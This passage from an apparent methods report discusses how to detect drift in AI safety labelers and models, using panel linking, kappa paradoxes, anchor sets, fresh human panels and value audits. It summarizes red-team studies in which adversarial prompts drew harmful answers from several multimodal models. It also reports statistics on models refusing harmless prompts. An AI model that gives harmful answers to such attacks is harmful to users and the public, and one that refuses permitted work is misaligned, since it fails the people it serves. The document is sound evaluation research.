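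The mixed model can estimate how harsh each of the 12 second-phase raters was relative to the other 11, because they all judged the same responses. It has no shared responses for comparing the 12 with the first 17. If we add an amount c to the severity of every second-phase rater and subtract c from the harmfulness of every second-phase model, the predicted ratings stay the same. To separate harsher raters from more harmful models, the mixed model assumes that both panels come from one pool of people with the same average severity.

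Even if that assumption is right, two small panels will differ by chance. The standard error of the difference in their average severity is about

0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) ≈ 0.23

This accounts for almost all the uncertainty in comparisons between generations, which have standard errors of about 0.24, compared with about 0.06 for comparisons within the first phase. At two of the larger standard errors (0.48), one panel's odds of giving a harmful rating would be about 1.6 times the other's, even if the models had not changed.

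The calculation doesn't account for systematic differences, such as stricter training for the second panel or a change in what people generally consider harmful. More ratings from the same 29 people would not remove either problem.

Examiners in education have dealt with this for decades. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, explains that separate tests need partial overlap in at least two of examinees, tasks and raters to be linked. Here the models are the examinees and the prompts are the tasks, so only the tasks overlap. Uto cites an earlier recommendation of at least five common raters and five common tasks, but notes that it came with no justification.

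A large dataset can still contain unconnected groups of raters. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyzed 142,030 marks from a British medical examination. The full dataset connected all the examiners, so their severity could be compared on one scale. When the researchers used only two consecutive sittings, the data split into 19 unconnected groups.

A fixed-prompt audit could link the two panels' ratings by mixing some of the old model's responses into the set the second panel rates. Suppose the first panel rated 19% of these old responses harmful and the second panel rated 24% of them harmful. If the second panel rated 27% of the new model's responses harmful, about 5 points of the apparent 8-point rise would be due to the change of panel. Bringing back some of the original raters would also help, although their own standards might have changed.

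### Results by model family

These figures come from the rating counts in the appendix to *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Each cell lists the older model's figure first and the newer model's second. A different panel judged each generation, which is a caveat to all the changes over time.

| Family | Rated at least mildly harmful | Rated at least moderately harmful | Marked as default refusals |
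|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 62.8% → 0.4% |
| Claude | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 12.9% → 1.4% |
| Pixtral | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 2.1% → 0.8% |
| Qwen | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 31.1% → 40.0% |

Ford and colleagues call the first measure the attack success rate. They report changes of +8 points for GPT, +10 for Claude, −7 for Pixtral and −5 for Qwen, which are close to the changes in the table.

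The first-phase rates in their main text do not fit. They are below 0.03 for Claude, and for GPT-4o they are 0.067 on prompts with images and 0.043 on text-only prompts. The newer models' rates in the same text are 0.19 to 0.20 for Claude and 0.26 to 0.27 for GPT. These figures would mean rises of at least 16 percentage points for Claude and about 21 for GPT.

Most of the mismatch probably comes from mixing two kinds of figure. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) reported the first phase separately, with raw rates of 0.11 for Claude and 0.19 for GPT-4o. It also reported mixed-model estimates of 0.028 and 0.067, which match the later text. These are probabilities for a typical prompt and a typical rater. They are lower than the average over all prompts because a minority of prompts produced much of the harm. Averaging over the spread that Van Doren and Ford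 estimated gives roughly 0.09 and 0.16, much closer to the raw rates. Comparing an old estimate for a typical prompt with a new raw rate therefore exaggerates the rise.

Some conflicts remain:

- The text-only rate of 0.043 for GPT-4o contradicts the appendix, which gives 0.30. The 2025 estimate of 0.191 does not explain it either.
- The appendix lists the older Claude at 0.09, but its own rating counts give 0.107. On the counts, Claude's rise is about 8.5 points rather than 10.
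- The text describes the appendix's pairwise comparisons of models as harm comparisons, but their values are differences in refusal. They cannot serve as tests of whether harm changed.

Even so, a uniformly harsher second panel would have raised the rates for all four families, and two of them fell, so it can't explain the whole pattern. Claude therefore probably became more harmful relative to Pixtral, whichever panel was harsher. This wouldn't follow if the second panel was stricter only about certain kinds of response, such as mild ones.

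The best-supported change is in the gap between text-only prompts and prompts with images. GPT-4o's rate was 30% on text-only prompts and 9% on prompts with images, while GPT-5's rates were 26% and 27%. The same panel judged both formats in each phase, so any overall harshness in its ratings largely cancels out of the gap. The change in the gap has a standard error of 0.08 in the mixed model, a third of the usual figure for comparisons between generations.

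The table also shows that GPT became more harmful by one cutoff and less harmful by another. The share of its ratings at "mildly harmful" rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while the share at "extremely harmful" fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Claude's rates rose on both measures. GPT's rise depends on how raters separated "not at all harmful" from "mildly harmful", the boundary where Ford and colleagues found that raters disagreed most often.

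Changing the cutoff can greatly change the measured rate even when the judgments are identical. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied two cutoffs to the same scores on a five-point scale. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them.

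### When fewer refusals look like more harm

A model that says only "I can't help with that" will usually get the lowest harm score. If it starts answering, some of its answers may be mildly harmful, and its measured harm will rise. The relation is

measured harm = (1 − r) × e

where r is the share of responses that are refusals and e is the share of the remaining responses that people rate harmful. Suppose e is 10% for both an old and a new model. If the old one refuses 60% of prompts, its measured harm is 4%. If the new one refuses none, its measured harm is 10%. The raters have applied the same standard throughout, and the answers themselves are no more harmful than before.

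GPT went further than this example. Excluding default refusals, 51.8% of GPT-4o's ratings were at least mildly harmful, compared with 26.7% of GPT-5's. The overall rate still rose because GPT-5 answered many more prompts. But the two percentages cover different sets of prompts. GPT-4o may have answered mainly the prompts that disguised their purpose well, and those might draw worse answers from any model. A fairer test would compare the models only on prompts that both answered.

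Excluding default refusals hardly changes the result for Claude. Its share of harmful ratings still rises from 12.2% to 19.4%, so fewer refusals explain little of the increase. The table also shows that GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate in the first phase and Qwen Omni had the highest in the second, which contradicts the claim by Ford and colleagues that Claude models had the highest rates in both.

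OpenAI deliberately changed GPT's behavior. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* confirms that all GPT-5 models use this approach. A refusal that offers safer alternatives may not count as a default refusal, so GPT-5 probably declined more than the reported 0.4% of requests.

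The pattern in GPT's ratings fits this policy. Yuan and colleagues used an AI grader to compare the unsafe answers of GPT-5 and the older o3 on biological prompts. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI intended fewer flat refusals and milder failures, so that part of GPT's change comes from new rules rather than drift. Ford and colleagues use "alignment drift" more broadly, for any change between generations.

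We can't tell from a fall in refusals alone whether harm has risen. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without added software for scientific work. With one addition, GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, and successful attacks fell slightly, from 2.7% to 1.3%. With another, GPT-5.5's refusal rate under an automated attack fell from 80% to 6%, but successful attacks rose from 2% to 60%.

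Frequent refusals also do not guarantee safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to toxic ones. One model refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still answered 11.7% of the toxic ones unsafely.

Al Hasan and Biswas sorted every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. A drift audit could record the same categories and give each response that is not a refusal a harm score. It also needs harmless prompts. All 726 prompts in the audit by Ford and colleagues were adversarial, and a model that had become too cautious could score very well on them while refusing ordinary questions about medicines.

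### Responses are not labels

These ratings are of the models' outputs, so they do not show how any AI labeler scored the models' training data. A biased labeler could have made GPT-5 more willing to give borderline answers, but so could a new policy, different training examples or greater general ability. The successor models may differ in other ways too. Pixtral Large, for instance, is bigger than Pixtral 12B.

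Labels could also drift without a visible effect on the responses, because a developer might correct the next model with other training or add a filter that blocks harmful output. Ford and colleagues accessed the models through the companies' public interfaces and could not see training data or moderation layers.

The rated responses could still serve as an anchor set for auditing successive labelers. Because one panel may have rated more harshly than the other, the developer should calculate the signed disagreement separately for each phase.

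### Why two generations cannot show a trend

An 8-point difference between two models could come from a single decision, such as OpenAI's new approach to refusals. It could also be one step in a steady rise, or a fluctuation that the next model reverses. *Longitudinal analysis of the ABCD® study* (Hawes, Littlefield and colleagues, 2025), a guide to data from a long-running study of adolescents, explains that two measurements cannot reveal the shape of a change, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

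The carry-over factor ρ can't be estimated from two measurements either, because the shift after one round is b whatever the value of ρ. A third measurement would allow an estimate, since the recursion from the opening section makes the second shift 1 + ρ times the first. For example, if the two shifts were 8 and 14 points, both measured from the first model, ρ would be 0.75. This assumes that b stays constant and that each generation is exactly one round. Commercial releases may not meet the second condition, since OpenAI released other models between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the number of labeling rounds between them is unknown. A fourth measurement would be the first that could test whether the recursion fits.

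Noise makes the estimate of ρ much less certain. If the true cumulative shifts were 8 and 14 points but a slightly harsher panel added 3 points to the last measurement, the estimate would rise from 0.75 to 1.13, and a shift that was leveling off would appear to accelerate. A third phase therefore needs to share raters or old responses with the first two. Otherwise, a new panel alone could change the apparent trend.

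## Asking new human raters when human standards may also move

A frozen anchor set gradually stops resembling the responses that a labeler handles every day. People ask about new topics, chatbots write differently, and new kinds of misuse appear. A fresh panel avoids this problem by labeling current responses:

1. The developer draws a random sample of items that the current labeler has just labeled.
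2. Newly recruited people label the same items under the written rules, without seeing the AI labels.
3. The developer compares the two sets of labels, then repeats the exercise in the next round with new items and new people.

A comparison with new human raters is harder to interpret than Li's anchor test, because the gap between the AI labeler and the raters can change even when the labeler does not. The raters may apply a different standard, or the new items may be more difficult.

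### Why total disagreement can miss drift

The simplest figure to track is the share of items on which the labeler and the panel disagree. In this invented example, people call 30% of items harmful in both rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels harmful | 20% | 22.5% |
| Labeler harmful, people harmless (over-flagging) | 10% | 12.5% |
| Labeler harmless, people harmful (under-flagging) | 10% | 7.5% |
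| Both labels harmless | 60% | 57.5% |
| Labeler's harmful rate | 30% | 35% |
| Total disagreement | 20% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Signed disagreement | 0 | +5 points |

The labeler has become stricter, but total disagreement is unchanged because over-flagging has risen by as much as under-flagging has fallen. Signed disagreement, which is over-flagging minus under-flagging, has risen from 0 to 5 points.

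Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, even improves. It corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own harmful rate. In round 1 it is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.52. In round 6 it falls to 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.56, because the two harmful rates now differ. The same 80% agreement therefore exceeds chance by more, and kappa rises to (0.80 − 0.56) / 0.44, or 0.55.

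Statisticians have known about this paradox since 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) shows that with agreement held at 60%, kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.24 when the disagreements became one-sided. The paper recommends the B-statistic instead, but it would be little help here because it falls only from 0.69 to 0.68 in the example above.

Kappa can also change when harmful items become rarer, even if the labeler and the people are as consistent as before. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half passed, with the same 53 agreements,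 kappa was 0.77. If a chatbot becomes safer, the kappa between its labeler and a human panel may fall for this reason alone.

Signed disagreement, which statisticians call the bias index, has a simple significance test. McNemar's test uses only the items on which the two raters disagree, and asks whether the disagreements split more unevenly than chance would explain. For b cases of over-flagging and c cases of under-flagging, the difference in standard errors is

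(b − c) / √(b + c)

If the panel in round 6 labeled 1,000 items, b would be 125 and c would be 75, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. This would show that the labeler is stricter than the panel in that round, but the developer has to compare the signed disagreement in two rounds to show that the labeler has become stricter.

One-sided errors can be large. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the worked examples in an AI judge's instructions. When most of the examples were "yes", the judge accepted answers 29.5 percentage points more often than the human consensus did on one set of questions. When the examples leaned equally far toward "no", its acceptance rate was close to the human one. Balancing the examples removed the inflation in the acceptance rate, but the judge remained unreliable on individual items, so a developer needs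 to record both the direction of the errors and their total.

### Correcting the AI's rate with a small human sample

A labeler can process every response, while people can afford to check only a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine the two. For a harmful rate, their estimate is

(average AI label on many items) + (average human label minus AI label on a few items)

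Suppose the AI labeler marks 35% of 50,000 responses as harmful. People label a random 1,000 of them and mark 31% as harmful, while the AI labeler marks 36% of the same 1,000. The human rate on this sample is 5 points lower than the AI rate, so the estimated human rate for all 50,000 responses is 35 − 5, or 30%.

The second term is the signed disagreement with its sign reversed. If it goes from 0 to −1, −2 and −3 points over successive rounds, the labeler is steadily becoming stricter relative to current human raters. Measuring this drift requires no additional labels.

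The estimate is correct on average even if the labeler is badly biased, but its precision depends on how closely the AI labels match the human ones. Its standard error is

√( V_diff / n + V_AI / N )

where V_diff is the variance of the human-minus-AI differences, V_AI is the variance of the AI labels, and n and N are the numbers of human-labeled and AI-labeled items. With the round 6 figures, the standard error is 1.42 percentage points, compared with 1.45 from the 1,000 human labels alone. A labeler that disagrees with people on a fifth of items therefore adds almost nothing.

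*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes an improved version that multiplies the AI labels by a weight, λ, in both terms. In this example, the best λ is about 0.53. It reduces the standard error to 1.22 points, the same as about 1,400 human labels would give without any AI labels. But the weighted correction no longer equals the signed disagreement, so a developer who uses it should also record the unweighted difference.

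The method has two conditions that a labeling loop can easily break. The developer must choose the items for human labeling at random or adjust for how it chose them. The labeler also must not have learned from the human labels used to correct it, or the correction would be too small.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a constructed example. A student tests a feature that makes a chatbot write more plainly, but the AI judge gives higher scores to long answers, and its scores show no measurable effect. The student then labels 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version wrote them, and the corrected result favors the feature. The correction works only if the human labels are good, and a drift audit also depends on whether people still apply the standard they used in earlier rounds.

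### What the gap shows when people change too

If the mix of items stays the same, then

change in signed disagreement = change in labeler's harmful rate − change in people's harmful rate

Very different histories can therefore give the same reading. All three cases below start with both rates at 30%.

| What happened | Labeler's rate now | People's rate now | Signed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
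| Labeler became stricter | 35% | 30% | +5 points |
| People became more lenient | 30% | 25% | +5 points |
| Both became stricter | 35% | 35% | 0 |

The last case is the most troubling, because the fresh panel gives the labeler a clean result.

Experimental evidence suggests that people's ethical standards can move without their intending it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to act as members of an ethics board and decide whether scientists should be allowed to carry out 240 proposed studies. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then began to reject ethically ambiguous proposals that they would have been less likely to reject at the start. Participants who continued to see unethical proposals at the same rate did not change.

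In simpler experiments, in which people decided whether dots were blue or purple, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, participants grew less willing to call a dot blue.

Successful safety training creates similar conditions. As a chatbot gives fewer harmful answers, raters see fewer of them and may start to call milder answers harmful. An AI labeler that kept its original standard would then seem too lenient. If the developer retrained it to match the raters, it would become stricter because the chatbot had improved.

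The direction of the shift is uncertain, however. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, most earlier research found the opposite effect, in which people became less likely to report a target when it was rare. Giving people feedback on each answer can affect the direction. Levari and colleagues also observed changes within a single task, not over months. A developer can reduce the risk by giving every panel the same proportion of clearly harmful items, then weighting the results to match ordinary traffic.

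### Two studies that asked people again

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a repeated panel for harmlessness. The researchers recruited 96 people in the United States and India to judge 990 conversations with a chatbot. Forty people rated each conversation, answering 24 questions about safety and one about whether it was understandable. Four months later, the researchers repeated the exercise with 96 people, 19 of whom had taken part the first time.

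They then counted how often each of those 19 people gave a different answer to the same question about the same conversation. Eleven did so at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers each person repeated. Someone who judged all 990 conversations on both occasions would have repeated 24,750 answers, so ten contradictions could be a trivial share. But 3,199 would be at least 12.9% of anyone's repeated answers.

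Aroyo and colleagues do not report whether the changed answers were mostly stricter or more lenient. The study is therefore good evidence that individual safety ratings are unstable, but it does not show that human standards drifted. The researchers could have tested for drift by comparing how often each group chose "unsafe", since both groups judged the same conversations.

The study also shows how unreliable a small panel can be. On about a quarter of the conversations, the votes for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly even, with 15 to 25 people on each side. If two panels of three people judged such a conversation, they would reach different majority verdicts about 43% to 50% of the time. These reversals are as likely to go one way as the other, but they add noise to every comparison between rounds.

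A study of research ideas shows how a change in human ratings can look like progress. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas from 0 to 10 twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, every researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, though the researchers did not know it would be repeated.

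Between the two occasions, the team adjusted its AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings and used it to select the second set of AI ideas. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. Subtracting each person's change on the unchanged idea turned the apparent gain into a change of −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

The study's title overstates this result. The 0.44-point rise was itself not statistically significant (interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the researchers may not have become more generous at all. The corrected interval is also consistent with a real improvement of 0.4 points. It is safer to conclude that the original gain was too small to distinguish from a change in the raters.

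Individual ratings were again unstable. A researcher's score for the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. Averages over many people are much steadier, but one control idea per person still leaves considerable noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more controls would help, but they would also lengthen a survey that already took 20 to 30 minutes. The raters' priorities seemed more stable than their scores, since the weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

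### Re-rating old items in every round

The remedy for shifting human standards is to include some old items in each new panel's work, which the 726-prompt audit did not do. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such repeated items as controls at every system update. The raters should not know which items are old.

Suppose the current labeler marks 35% of new items as harmful and the new panel marks 33%. The signed disagreement is only 2 points. The new panel also labels a set of old items and marks 33% of them as harmful, where the original panel marked 30%. People have therefore become about 3 points stricter, so the labeler is about 2 + 3 = 5 points too strict by the original human standard.

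This correction assumes that people's standards have shifted as much on the new items as on the old ones. The developer can partly check this assumption by having the current labeler score the old items too. If the share it labels harmful has also risen by 5 points since the first round, the two methods agree.

The old items can go to new raters, returning raters, or both. New raters' answers show the total difference between the two panels, including the effect of who joined and who left, while returning raters' answers show whether the same individuals have changed. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) found that this distinction mattered for Community Notes, where volunteers rate proposed notes on social media posts. The number of raters rose from 6,155 to 12,813 between the study's two periods. People who took part in both became modestly more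 selective in their ratings, but the arrival of new volunteers partly hid this shift.

Returning raters may remember their earlier answers, so a long gap and many items help. A few dozen repeats can also miss a substantial change. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether uses of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. Each unknowingly labeled 80 items twice, and one gave the same label both times on 61 items, the other on 67. McNemar's test showed no significant shift toward or away from "annoying" for either annotator. Yet one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on items from 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labeled on a different day. A rise of that size would change only three or four labels among 80 repeats.

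### Renewing the anchors without losing the baseline

A developer has to replace anchors occasionally because topics change and some items leak into training data. Replacing the whole set at once would make the results no longer comparable with earlier rounds, because a change in the labeler's gap could come from the new items.

To keep results comparable when the anchor set changes, the current labeler scores both the outgoing and the incoming anchors in one round. Suppose its signed disagreement is 4 points on the old set and 1 point on the new set. The labeler is the same, so the 3-point difference comes from the items and their human labels. If the next labeler has a signed disagreement of 2 points on the new set, adding the 3-point difference gives 5 points on the old scale.

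One panel should label both the old and new anchor sets during the overlap. Otherwise, the new set might get stricter raters, and part of the 3 points would come from a change in human standards. The original labels for the old set should stay on file, since the difference between them and the panel's new labels for that set measures that change.

If each handover has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, nine handovers will add about 3 points of uncertainty to a comparison with the first round. A steady shift of half a point per round would then be hard to detect. Keeping a permanent core of anchors avoids this problem, because each new labeler can be compared directly with the first. The developer can then replace the remaining anchors, for example a quarter at a time, and use the replacements to cover new topics.

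### Weekly samples at Netflix

In 2026, two companies published accounts of systems that use new human labels to monitor AI judges. Neither judge labels harmlessness for model training, but the designs are relevant.

At Netflix, AI judges check short explanations of why the service recommended a film or series. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 explanations, with fixed proportions that the judge accepted at once, accepted after revision or rejected, and extra weight on new titles. At least three people label each explanation, and the majority decides the reference label.

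The team then scores the judge and each person against that majority. The judge passes if

judge's score ≥ average human score − 2 × standard deviation of the human scores

For example, if three people score 0.94, 0.90 and 0.86, the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the judge must score at least 0.82, which is two standard deviations below the average. If they score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 in a harder week, the judge needs only 0.65. The lower threshold avoids penalizing the judge for items that people also find difficult. But in weeks when people disagree more, the judge can become much worse without triggering an alert.

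The rule also compares the judge with that week's raters rather than with its own past scores. In the easier week above, a judge that started at 0.90 and lost half a percentage point each week could decline for about 16 weeks before falling below 0.82. A plot of its scores over time would show the decline earlier. The judge stayed within the human range throughout a trial with tens of millions of members, but the trial lasted five weeks, which is too short to test for slow drift.

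Netflix does separate the two directions of error. One score is the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects, and another is the share of good ones that it accepts. If "bad" meant "harmful" in the earlier example, the first score would rise from 67% to 75% and the second would fall from 86% to 82%, so the drift would be visible in the pair.

When Netflix tunes its judges, however, it gives the first score three times the weight of the second. Kong and colleagues chose this because a bad explanation that the judge accepts might reach members, while a good one that it rejects is only revised or dropped. With these weights, the stricter labeler in the example would get the higher total if a third score, for the quality of the judge's reasons, stayed the same. In a harmlessness loop, repeating this preference every round could push labels steadily toward strictness.

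Netflix also adds the fresh labels to the data it uses to tune its judges. This should help bring a drifting judge back toward agreement with people, but it makes those items unsuitable as anchors later. When reviewers notice a recurring problem, the company revises the guidelines for both the raters and the judges. Agreement between them may then stay high while both adopt a new standard. Measuring how far the standard had moved would require items labeled before the revision.

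### Blind review at Meta

Meta uses AI judges to assess conversations between customers and automated business agents. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe several levels of human review:

- An initial reviewer labels the conversation without seeing the judge's label. If the two labels match, that label is final.
- If they differ, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides.
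- Top annotators audit a sample of decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

Meta uses the resolved disagreements to refresh a tiered collection of reference items. It tests reviewers on these items, sometimes by placing them unannounced among ordinary work. It keeps a separate, static set for testing new versions of the judge. This combination resembles a rotating anchor set with a permanent core.

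The audits showed that routine checks can be misleading. Luo and Gao measured the judge's net detection rate, which is the share of real problems it detects minus the share of sound conversations it wrongly flags. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The judge had been in use for more than a year and its individual components had acceptable scores, but in the first audit its net detection rate for failures of the agent's abilities was −0.022. By the last reported audit, the rate had risen to 0.550.

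Net detection rate has the same weakness as kappa, because it combines two kinds of error in one number. In the earlier example it would rise from 0.52 to 0.57 as the labeler became stricter. A drift monitor should therefore report the detection rate and the false-flag rate separately.

The scores of Meta's human reviewers rose too, by 0.11 to 0.16 over four and a half months. The company was revising guidelines, training reviewers and updating the judge at the same time, so the cause is unclear. Later, the reviewers' labels fully matched the audit reference. Luo and Gao treat this as a loss of measurement, not as evidence of perfect reviewers, because the audit no longer provided an independent check.

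If the judge and the initial reviewer share a bias, they may agree on a wrong label, and nobody will review it again unless an audit happens to include it. A drift audit should therefore send some of the items they agreed on to people who had no part in the original decision.

### Raters who have been influenced by AI

Meta hides the judge's label from its initial reviewers because people tend to defer to suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labeling, cites research showing that AI suggestions make people's labels for text more alike. Showing raters the AI label will therefore hide some of the disagreements that a drift monitor measures. If raters adopted the AI label in 40% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, a true signed disagreement of 5 points would appear as 3.

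*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people with favorable attitudes toward AI left more of an AI's wrong labels uncorrected. More skeptical people were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct labels. The task had objective answers, so raters could in principle check the AI's suggestions. If enthusiasm for AI grew among the people a company recruits, its AI labeler could seem to agree with humans more each year without improving.

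Meta's stronger reviewers see the AI label and its reasoning by design. Their decisions may be better informed as a result, but those decisions are not independent of the AI judge, so only the initial blind labels should count toward signed disagreement.

Blind labeling doesn't protect against influence that happens before the task. People who use chatbots every day may gradually adopt the chatbots' standards for what is harmful. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that exposure to AI-generated material can alter people's standards and beliefs. If raters' standards moved toward the labeler's in this way, new panels would disagree with the labeler less over time. Re-rating old items would show that human standards had changed, but not whether AI was the cause. Kilov and colleagues warn about AI-written survey answers, which would also make a supposedly human panel partly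 a second AI labeler.

### Whose judgment a panel represents

A change in who is on the panel can look like a change in human standards. If one group of people calls 25% of items harmful and another calls 35% harmful, a panel split equally between them will average 30%. If the next panel has 30% from the first group and 70% from the second, the average will rise to 32%, even though nobody's standards have changed.

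Safety ratings can differ between groups in this way. In the four-month study by Aroyo and colleagues, American raters gave ratings much more similar to one another's than to those of Indian raters. Women's ratings were also similar to one another and significantly different from men's.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) published these ratings in *DICES Dataset*, along with a second set that allows more detailed comparisons. For the second set, they recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. Everyone rated the same 350 conversations, so a difference between groups cannot come from one group having seen worse material.

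Even with this careful design, the panel was not perfectly balanced. The researchers removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were in the youngest of the three age groups. A developer who repeats a panel should use the same recruitment targets and quality filter each time, then weight the groups equally or to match a chosen population. Otherwise, a stricter filter alone could change the harmful rate.

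Consistent recruitment makes rounds comparable, but it doesn't settle whose standard the labeler should follow. A panel drawn from one country could measure change very precisely and still be a poor reference for users elsewhere. Meta also chooses whose standard counts, though less visibly, when it reassigns reviewers who do badly on reference items, a practice that moved more than 70 reviewers to other work. This is sensible when the reference items have clear answers, but on ethical questions it could gradually remove people who hold a reasonable minority view.

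Shifts can cancel out across groups of people, as they can across topics, if a labeler moves closer to one group's standard and further from another's. Calculating the signed disagreement separately for each group would show this.

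## Audits of the moral and political values that successive models express

Outside researchers rarely have the access to the labeler that anchor sets and fresh panels require. They can still question each new chatbot about morals and politics, or study its conversations, to see whether the values it expresses have changed. For example, if a labeling loop were making models more cautious, later chatbots might give more warnings. Such audits are easier to run than tests of the labeler, but they measure the labels only indirectly.

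### Values in real conversations

One such audit is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026. It covers 309,815 conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task. The researchers drew equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages, which gave them about 5,000 conversations for each combination. They extracted the values in four steps:

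1. They took 3,307 values from an earlier Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), and grouped them by hand into 339 broader ones, such as accuracy and encouragement.
2. A Claude model marked each of the 339 as present or absent in Claude's side of the conversation. It also labeled the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.
3. The researchers adjusted the results statistically for task, topic and user values.
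4. They looked for values that tend to appear together and reduced the labels to four scales: deference to caution, warmth to rigor, depth to brevity, and candor to execution.

The scale from deference to caution is the closest to harmlessness. Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations toward caution, while Opus 4.6 was 0.09 toward deference and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 in the same direction. The two versions of Opus differed by 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time.

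Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic, so drawing equally from each language prevents a change in the mix of languages from looking like a change in Claude. The statistical adjustment removes other differences, but only those that the labels recorded. Anthropic did not assign users to models at random, so people who used Opus 4.7 may have made riskier requests on the same topics. The adjustment would also hide part of Opus 4.7's caution if the model's warnings lead users to talk about safety, because it controls for the values users express.

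According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6 assigned the value labels. Because one labeler scored all three models, a change in the labeler cannot explain the differences between them. But Sonnet 4.6 was one of those models, and it might treat its own style as normal. The researchers reviewed some labels by hand and tested the method on 800 translated conversations. If Anthropic repeats the audit with a newer labeler, it will need to relabel some of the 2026 conversations with that labeler, or a change in the labeler could look like a change in Claude's values.

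The scales are also relative, since each position is a distance from the average of all the conversations. The three models' positions must therefore roughly cancel out, and the scales would not show it if all three had become more cautious than the models of 2025. Anthropic's description of Opus 4.7 as the most rigorous of the three is also slightly inconsistent with the positions. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.17 toward warmth and Opus 4.6 was 0.10 toward rigor, so Opus 4.7 should be about 0.07 toward rigor, which is less than Opus 4.6.

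Comparing two versions of Opus gives only one change, which cannot show a trend. Adding the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would allow a first test of whether the move toward caution continued.

### Fixed tests over three generations

Asking every model the same questions removes the problem of changing users. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for three generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), using models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used five tests, one on truthfulness, two on social stereotypes, one on recognizing toxic statements and one on when to refuse a request. Each test had 200 questions and was run with three wordings of the instructions, giving 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers. A program read the chosen option from each answer, so scoring did not depend on an AI classifier that could drift.

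The researchers calculated how much each line's score on each test changed from one generation to the next. The 40 changes averaged 8.00 percentage points in absolute value.

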